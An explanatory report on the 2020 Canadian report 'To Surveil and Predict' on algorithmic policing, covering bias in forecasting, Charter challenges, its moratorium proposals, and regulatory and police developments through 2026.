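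Even the direction of the bias can be uncertain. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which uses Baltimore data, warns that the bias could reverse over longer runs. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a possible check, which is to compare an area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas. An unusual pattern would show police where to look more closely, but not how much crime was missing from the record.

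Complaint data are therefore an improvement on arrests and street checks, and the strongest version of the feedback argument does not fit Vancouver well, but the forecasts are still not neutral. *To Surveil and Predict* adds that warning a block watch about a likely burglary could lead residents to suspect anyone who looks out of place, a bias that no choice of training data would prevent.

The best field evidence on race comes from a predictive policing trial in Los Angeles, which compared patrols guided by an algorithm with patrols guided by crime analysts (CEBCP, *Micro Places*). *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used arrest data from the trial and reported no significant differences between the two in the proportion of arrests by racial or ethnic group. This is evidence against the claim that software must make arrests more discriminatory.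 But the trial would also find no difference if both methods sent officers to over-policed areas. PredPol's founders also took part in the research, and a short trial might miss a bias that builds up over years.

### Proving discrimination in court

"To Surveil and Predict" makes two further equality arguments. The first is that people who depend on public services or live on the street have more records in government databases, so software has more chances to flag them. The second is that police tend to aim these tools at street crime. Desmond Cole told the researchers that the technology "only seems to be good to expose the crimes of the poor". Canadian courts do not generally treat poverty as a protected characteristic under section 15, so a claimant would usually need to show a link to race, disability or another recognized ground.

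*Ewert v Canada* (2018) shows how difficult that can be. Jeffrey Ewert, an Indigenous prisoner, challenged psychological risk assessments that nobody had properly validated for Indigenous people. After 18 years of litigation, the Supreme Court found that the prison service had breached its statutory duty to use accurate information. But it rejected his section 15 claim because he had not shown that the tools overestimated the risk that Indigenous prisoners posed.

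After the report was published, the Supreme Court majority in *Fraser v Canada* (October 2020) accepted that a neutral rule can discriminate through its effects, and that claimants can use statistics to show this without proving why the rule hurts their group. But in *R v Sharma* (2022), a five-to-four majority stressed that claimants must show that the law itself created or contributed to the disproportionate impact, and that a history of disadvantage is not enough.

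*Sharma* makes crime forecasts harder to challenge because a claimant would have to separate the effect of the software from the effect of earlier policing, and police hold most of the data needed to do that. This strengthens the report's case for making the government prove that an algorithm does not discriminate, though lawmakers would have to make that change.

### Can a forecast justify a stop?

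Section 9 protects people from arbitrary detention. To detain someone briefly during an investigation, police need reasonable suspicion, meaning objective facts that point to a reasonable possibility that the person is involved in a crime. An arrest requires stronger grounds. In *R v Chehil* (2013), the Supreme Court said that suspicion must concern a specific person, not just an activity or a location.

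A location forecast does not meet that standard. Even if a burglar will strike within a certain 500-metre square in the next two hours, nearly everyone else there is innocent. A forecast about a person comes closer, but it still estimates what people with similar records tend to do, not what this person has done today. Robertson and colleagues adopt the American law professor Andrew Ferguson's point that a risk prediction does not make a person's behaviour any more suspicious.

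The reasoning in "To Surveil and Predict" amounts to asking whether an officer would have had lawful grounds for a stop without the forecast. Stopping a man in a forecast area because he is trying the back doors of several shops would pass this test, since his behaviour would justify a stop anywhere. If the officer stops him only because he is walking through the area with a backpack, the stop fails because the grounds for it depend on the forecast.

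"To Surveil and Predict" is not entirely consistent about how strict the rule should be. According to its privacy chapter, predictions alone are unlikely ever to provide reasonable grounds. The chapter on liberty rules out any police use of predictions to justify arrests or detentions. Yet the due process chapter requires any tool that police use for this purpose to be reliable and unbiased, which seems to imply that some tool might qualify.

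The weaker claim, that a forecast is not enough by itself, has firm legal support. It is less clear whether a forecast can be one factor among several. Courts consider all the circumstances together, and facts that are innocent individually can together justify suspicion. Chehil had bought a one-way ticket with cash shortly before an overnight flight and had checked a single bag. Police associated these and other facts with drug couriers, and the Supreme Court accepted that together they gave police reasonable suspicion. Like a forecast, an officer's experience is a kind of statistical generalization.

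But the details of Chehil's ticket and bag concerned his own conduct. A closer comparison for location forecasts is *R v Mann* (2004), in which the Supreme Court said that a neighbourhood's high crime rate does not by itself justify detention, and is relevant only so far as it reflects a person's proximity to a particular crime. By analogy, a court might give a forecast a little weight when police are already investigating a burglary nearby, and hardly any otherwise.

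There are practical reasons to prefer the stricter rule. People often defer to automated judgements even when they have reason to doubt them (automation bias), and *To Surveil and Predict* cites research suggesting that training does little to reduce this. An officer who relies on a forecast may also count the same information twice, if the records used by the software are already why the officer thinks the area is dangerous. In *R v Le* (2019), the Supreme Court accepted research showing that police disproportionately target racialized and low-income communities, and the majority said such research would help courts decide whether a detention was arbitrary. Defendants can therefore use such research to challenge suspicion based on data from those communities.

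In its chapter on liberty, "To Surveil and Predict" identifies no Canadian detention that police justified with a forecast. The immediate risk was that an officer sent to an area where software had forecast crime might find ordinary behaviour more suspicious and never mention the software.

### Secret or unexplainable software

Section 7 allows the state to take away someone's liberty only in accordance with the principles of fundamental justice. One of these is the right to make a full defence. Under *R v Stinchcombe* (1991), prosecutors must therefore give the defendant all relevant information in their possession, with exceptions such as privileged material.

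Robertson and colleagues say disclosure about algorithmic tools should include an explanation of how the model works, the training and input data, the weight of each factor, test results and vendor contracts. They argue that if the vendor claims a trade secret or nobody can explain the model, police cannot use it in a way that affects someone's liberty.

Vancouver's system would have trouble meeting that standard. The software retrained itself every three weeks. Prox said he could check whether its forecasts were accurate but could not say "what weighting it's putting on what factors". The problem was still hypothetical, since no prosecution is known to have relied on the forecasts.

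*To Surveil and Predict* uses the American case *State v Loomis* (2016) to warn about trade secrets. A Wisconsin judge had considered a score from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The company would not reveal how the software weighed the factors, but the state's Supreme Court found no breach of due process. Canada's trade agreement with the United States and Mexico could make such secrecy harder to prevent, because it bars governments from demanding source code as a condition of sale or use. The agreement makes an exception for specific investigations and court proceedings, but by then police may already have used the software on someone.

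The demand for a complete explanation may go too far. Canadian courts accept evidence from drug-sniffing dogs based on training and past performance, although nobody can say exactly how a dog reached its conclusion. A defendant might learn more from good test results, broken down by race and neighbourhood, than from a list of mathematical weights. The report's comparison with expert witnesses allows for a similar approach, since judges must decide whether an expert's evidence is reliable enough to hear, but this would require independent testing.

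Disclosure rules also do little when software only influences where police look. If police patrol a street because of a forecast and an officer then sees a crime, prosecutors may consider the forecast irrelevant and leave it out of the file.

### People who never know

Section 24 of the Charter lets people whose rights the state has violated ask a court for a remedy, such as damages, but they first have to know about the violation. Someone flagged by software may notice only that police stop them more often, and may never face a charge that would reveal the records.

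Robertson and colleagues illustrate the risk of relying on faulty data with the Canadian Police Information Centre, the national database of criminal records, which has been widely criticized as inaccurate and out of date. People often discover a mistake only after a wrongful arrest or a lost job, and it can be hard to find out which agencies hold the false information. Some courts have found no Charter violation when an officer arrested someone because of a database error but honestly believed the record. If judges treated forecasts the same way, a person arrested because of faulty software could be left without a remedy if the officer sincerely trusted it. Robertson and colleagues think courts would be slower to excuse reliance on new technology without independent evidence that it works.

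## What did it recommend, and what has happened since?

Robertson and colleagues made 20 recommendations, which they wanted governments and police to apply to software already in use as well as to anything new. They singled out seven priorities:

1. Governments should place moratoriums on software that processes historic police data in bulk, and on any tool that fails tests of reliability, necessity and proportionality.
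2. The federal government should set up a judicial inquiry into how police reuse historic data.
3. Governments should make those three tests a condition for using any algorithmic policing tool.
4. Police should immediately tell the public and privacy commissioners which tools they are using, developing or buying.
5. Provinces should issue directives that require an algorithmic impact assessment before use, annual public reports and independent scientific review.
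6. Police should never rely on a prediction to justify interfering with someone's liberty, and should get a judge's authorization before using surveillance tools at public gatherings or online.
7. Governments and police should involve outside experts, including people from the communities that the justice system affects most.

The inquiry would examine what data police hold, how long they keep it and what biases it contains. It would also produce guidance on equality law, because courts had mostly applied section 15 of the Charter to legislation and had said much less about police actions.

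The provincial directives fill a gap in federal policy. Since April 2019, federal departments have had to complete an impact assessment before they automate decisions, but the rule does not cover provincial or municipal police. Robertson and colleagues also considered the federal assessment too weak to copy. It has about 60 questions, nearly all multiple choice or yes/no, takes an estimated 35 minutes and requires no supporting documents. Calgary's draft privacy assessment of Palantir, by comparison, ran to nearly 50 pages. The authors wanted an assessment that includes consultation with affected communities and covers the option of not using the tool. A minister would also have to approve any tool that could impair rights.

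Under the report's recommendations, police could surveil a public gathering only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that there was a specific threat and that surveillance would produce results they needed to deal with it. General monitoring of a peaceful protest would almost certainly not meet this test.

### Which tools would the moratoriums stop?

The first moratorium would cover software that relies on historic police data, and would last until the judicial inquiry finished its review. It would have stopped Vancouver's burglary forecasts. These used only crimes the public reported, but Robertson and colleagues doubted that this removed the bias. The moratorium would also have applied to Saskatoon's missing-children model and, on a natural reading, to facial recognition that searches old mugshots.

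The second moratorium would have no fixed end date. It would apply to each tool until someone independent has verified that the tool is reliable, and an assessment has shown that police need it and that its benefits justify its costs and harms. The report recommended that governments start with facial recognition. The moratorium would cover Clearview AI, which searched images from the internet, as well as licence plate readers and social media monitoring. Police could keep using a plate reader that met the conditions.

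The introduction to the recommendations goes further, calling for "nation-wide moratoriums on all algorithmic policing technologies" until inquiries are complete and safeguards are in place. This broader version would delay the use of even a plate reader that passed every test. The narrower version appears in the executive summary, the priority list and the detailed recommendations, so it is the better guide to what the authors proposed.

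Both moratoriums would leave a government with difficult decisions about what to allow. Software that simply maps last month's burglaries also processes historic police data, and the recommendation does not clearly exempt it. "To Surveil and Predict" also sets no maximum error rate for a "reliable" tool. Under its proposed directives, police would carry out the impact assessment themselves, so the outside review would be very important.

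### The ancillary recommendations

The other recommendations matter mainly where governments allow police to keep a tool. Several are about data. The report recommends that police audit their databases, make it easier for people to correct errors, and automatically destroy mugshots and fingerprints when police lay no charges or the charges do not proceed. Destroying these records would shrink the collections that Calgary and Toronto police search with facial recognition.

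Robertson and colleagues also wanted Parliament to rewrite the warrant rules so that police would need a judge's approval before running an algorithm on data they already hold. They said schools, social services, transit agencies and companies should generally not pass data to police, and that any exception should be in a written agreement sent to the privacy commissioner.

This advice could have limited the Saskatoon lab, which hoped to add social media data to its police records. But the authors recommend the lab as a model of public control, because it built its software in-house with academic partners under university ethics rules.

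"To Surveil and Predict" recommended that police forces using these tools write down their policies, monitor for bias and audit who searches the system. The authors had found that some good practices depended on a single employee who championed them. The report also recommended that privacy commissioners have the power and money to investigate without waiting for a complaint. In 2020, the only provinces and territories that expressly gave them that power were British Columbia, Alberta, Newfoundland and Labrador, the Northwest Territories and Nunavut.

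"To Surveil and Predict" recommends that governments pay for expert witnesses when defendants cannot afford them. It also recommends that governments publish the source code of algorithmic policing software by default, or let independent experts examine it confidentially when there is a good reason for secrecy. Vendors would have to waive trade secret claims for these reviews as a condition of sale.

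### How did people respond?

Press accounts often simplified the moratoriums. The Logic opened its story with a call to halt algorithmic policing until an inquiry was complete, and described the narrower proposal on historic police data further down. It also said the report recommended that police never use the tools as the "sole basis" for an arrest or detention. The report's recommendation is stricter and would bar police from relying on predictions at all for that purpose.

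The Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine also described a moratorium on algorithmic policing in general. Robertson told the magazine she saw no reason for Canada to invest in "dangerous experiments" that seemed to have had questionable results elsewhere. She added that the spending could divert money from mental health treatment and other services that keep people out of the justice system. That is a good argument against a tool with no proven benefit, but a weaker one against a cheap tool that worked.

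Readers mostly got the police side second-hand. Khoo told The Logic that police sources thought the software could help them use their resources more efficiently by sending officers where crime was more likely. She said the savings did not justify the human rights problems. National Magazine quoted no police response.

The coverage therefore included little about the downsides of a pause. The first moratorium is hardest to justify for Saskatoon's model, because its first purpose was to get help to children before they went missing. A long inquiry would delay that help if the model worked, but nobody had yet shown that it did.

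A review on Jotwell, a website where legal academics recommend recent scholarship, praised the report's method and equality analysis. The reviewer particularly liked the account of how the authors negotiated their FOI requests, which legal articles rarely describe. On the recommendations, the reviewer mainly argued that policy can be broader and more preventive than litigation. A court can usually rule only on the case in front of it, after the alleged harm. Robertson similarly told National Magazine that a court case comes "at a late stage".

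The Jotwell reviewer also suggested that the extra visibility of people who use public services might be a worse problem in Canada than in the United States, because Canada generally provides more services. But the reviewer noted that Canadian governments share surprisingly little information with each other.

### Did any government impose a moratorium?

No Canadian government appears to have adopted either moratorium as proposed, and the federal government does not appear to have called the judicial inquiry. In November 2026, National Magazine's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* described local police as still free to decide which AI tools to use. In its *Project Overview*, the Law Commission of Ontario, a provincial law reform body, calls its October 2026 study the first comprehensive one of AI in Canadian criminal justice, which suggests that no judge had already led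 a national inquiry into a large part of the subject.

The official proposal closest to the report's came from the House of Commons committee on privacy and ethics in October 2022. It recommended a federal moratorium on facial recognition by federal police and private industry, unless they consulted the privacy commissioner or had a judge's authorization. This was weaker than the 2020 proposal because they could go ahead after consulting the commissioner, even without approval. It also left out municipal police, who were the main users of mugshot searches. The government did not impose the moratorium.

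### Toronto's policy on AI

The Toronto Police Services Board, the civilian body that oversees the city's police, drafted an AI policy in 2021 and asked for public comment. The draft sorted tools by risk and barred some of the most dangerous. It classed facial recognition as high risk, which still allowed police to use it with oversight.

In *Submission to the Toronto Police Services Board’s Use of New Artificial Intelligence*, Thomasen, Dunn and Robertson (2021) described Toronto's force as the first in Canada to start work on such a policy. They supported the effort but asked for an immediate moratorium on tools that did not meet the three tests from 2020, citing *To Surveil and Predict* as the source of this recommendation. Khoo reviewed and signed the submission.

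Thomasen and colleagues also objected that the draft did not treat a lack of independent validation as a sign of high risk, so police could end up relying on a vendor's marketing. The board's consultation page had listed software that transcribes body-camera audio as low risk, but they pointed out that it can misquote people who speak in vernacular English, particularly those from racially marginalized communities, and that the errors could affect evidence. They also wanted the board to assess the tools its police already had.

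One of their suggestions seems to go too far. The draft barred mass surveillance, which it defined as "indiscriminate covert monitoring". They proposed changing the definition to "discriminate or indiscriminate monitoring", so that the ban would also cover open surveillance of a particular group. Read literally, though, the new definition would also cover watching a single suspect.

The board adopted its policy in February 2022. The policy still sorts tools by risk and requires police to get the board's approval before adopting a new high-risk tool. It therefore meets part of the 2020 demand for public oversight, but not the demand for a moratorium.

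### What privacy commissioners found

Privacy commissioners acted more forcefully than legislators. In February 2021 the federal commissioner and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta found that Clearview AI had broken privacy law by collecting images of people in Canada and turning them into biometric data without consent. Clearview argued that it did not need consent because the images were public. In December 2021 the three provincial commissioners ordered the company to stop collecting such images and to delete those it had.

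In June 2021, the federal privacy commissioner found that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act by using Clearview. The commissioner reasoned that a federal body cannot collect personal information from a company that gathered it illegally. The RCMP disputed that it had a duty to check the company's practices, but it agreed to follow the commissioner's recommendations and set up a program to review new technologies before officers use them.

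In February 2024 the commissioner reported on Project Wide Awake, the RCMP's social media monitoring, and found that the force had again done too little to check whether its suppliers collected data lawfully.

In May 2022 the federal, provincial and territorial privacy commissioners published joint guidance on police use of facial recognition. Under it, police should make sure they have legal authority, show that a use is necessary and proportionate, and assess the privacy effects beforehand. Robertson and colleagues had proposed similar requirements, but commissioners had applied necessity and proportionality to surveillance long before 2020, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the report influenced the guidance. The guidance did not create new law, and the commissioners asked legislators to define when police may use facial recognition and to prohibit other uses.

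### Bills that left police out

The main federal attempt to regulate AI would have done little about policing. Bill C-27, introduced in June 2022, included an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act aimed at private companies. The Act excluded federal institutions such as the RCMP, and municipal police were outside its main purpose. The bill died in January 2025 when prorogation ended the parliamentary session.

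In 2024, Ontario passed Bill 194, which lets the province regulate how public bodies use AI but leaves most of the detail to later regulations. The Law Commission argued that the bill's aims should include human rights and procedural fairness as well as privacy, according to Law360's *Ontario AI legislation is in need of significant amendment, law commission says*. The commission also warned against leaving courts to regulate AI case by case, because a criminal case can depend on a narrow set of technical facts. Jotwell's reviewer had seen the same weakness in constitutional litigation.

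### What police have adopted

Facial recognition spread while these discussions continued. Edmonton police began using a system in 2022, and York and Peel police launched a shared one in 2024. All three forces already had these plans in 2020. The Law Commission of Ontario's *LCO Vancouver Roundtable Report* (2025) describes "considerable and growing interest" in the technology among Canadian governments and police.

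In December 2025 Edmonton police went further and tested body cameras that compare the faces of people near an officer with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Officers received no alerts on the street, and staff reviewed the matches later. Unlike a mugshot search, which usually starts with an image from an investigation, the cameras can scan passers-by whom police have no reason to suspect.

Licence plate cameras have also become more capable. Montreal police confirmed in August 2026 that they had used one in a targeted investigation. Global News' *Montreal police confirm use of licence-plate camera in targeted investigation* (2026) reports that the technology can record vehicle characteristics as well as plates, and that investigators can search the data later. A camera that only checks for stolen cars can discard all other plates, but a searchable record of every passing vehicle raises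 the problem of aggregation that worried the authors in 2020.

Vancouver police announced licence plate recognition and six drones in June 2026, Global News reported in *Drones, licence plate recognition, part of Vancouver police’s new tech* (2026). The drones are part of a "Drone as First Responder" program, which is the first in Canada to use this model of drone. The force's drone pilots made more than 800 flights between 11 June and 13 July, during the men's football World Cup, according to the Canadian Press in *Vancouver police tell of drones, drunks and record deployment* (2026). The Calgary Police Service started a 90-day trial of first-responder drones on 10 September 2026 to test whether they improve emergency response and safety.

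A drone that only sends live video to an officer is not algorithmic policing as the 2020 report defines it. It would count if software identified faces or tracked people in the footage, and police could add such software later without buying new aircraft. A policy that covers only the original purchase could miss that change.

It is unclear whether Vancouver's burglary forecasting and the Saskatoon lab were still operating in late 2026. Growth since 2020 has been clearest in surveillance tools, which were already more common than predictive ones.

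### The Law Commission of Ontario's proposals

In October 2026 the Law Commission of Ontario published the final report of its project on AI in criminal justice, with 29 recommendations. The commission had heard from more than 1,400 people across the province, according to National Magazine. It had worked with the Citizen Lab as a co-host of the 2019 symposium that informed *To Surveil and Predict*.

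| Issue | *To Surveil and Predict*, 2020 | Law Commission of Ontario, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who should act | All levels of government, and police | Mainly Ontario |
| Risky tools | Two moratoriums, then limits or bans | A framework of risk categories and safeguards |
| Disclosure | Immediate disclosure and annual reports | A public registry of AI systems |
| Checks before use | Impact assessments and independent review | Standard risk assessments and purchasing rules |
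| Oversight | Ministers, judges and existing commissioners | A new supervisory body for AI in criminal justice |
| Court cases | Source code, full disclosure and paid experts | Rules for AI evidence and better access to justice |

Both sets of proposals would make police reveal their tools, assess them before use and give defendants a realistic chance to challenge them. The Law Commission's proposed supervisory body also addresses a weakness in the 2020 plan, which spread oversight across many bodies. Until the new body exists, the commission would give extra duties to Ontario's Inspector General of Policing and the agency that handles complaints about police, among others.

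Robertson and colleagues and the Law Commission of Ontario differ most on what should happen in the meantime. Robertson and colleagues wanted police to stop using many tools until an inquiry or an assessment had cleared them. In its own summary, the commission writes of promoting "responsible AI deployment" and does not mention a moratorium. Its risk categories could still lead to bans, and its earlier *Executive Summary and Consultation Questions* (2025) asked the public about prohibited uses.

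The people involved may partly explain the difference. The 2020 report had no police reviewers, while the commission's advisory committee included a Toronto police official and staff from the ministries responsible for police and prosecutors, as well as civil liberties and legal aid lawyers. The commission reports broad agreement on clear legal standards and meaningful oversight, which are easier to agree on than which tools police should give up.

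The commission also had to cover uses of AI that were not an issue in 2020. National Magazine reports that Canadian prosecutors may use approved prompts in Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to research the law and draft memos, and that newer tools include software for drafting police reports. The proposed rules for AI-made or AI-enhanced evidence respond to such changes. Ontario cannot write all of these rules alone, because the federal government shares responsibility for criminal evidence and procedure.
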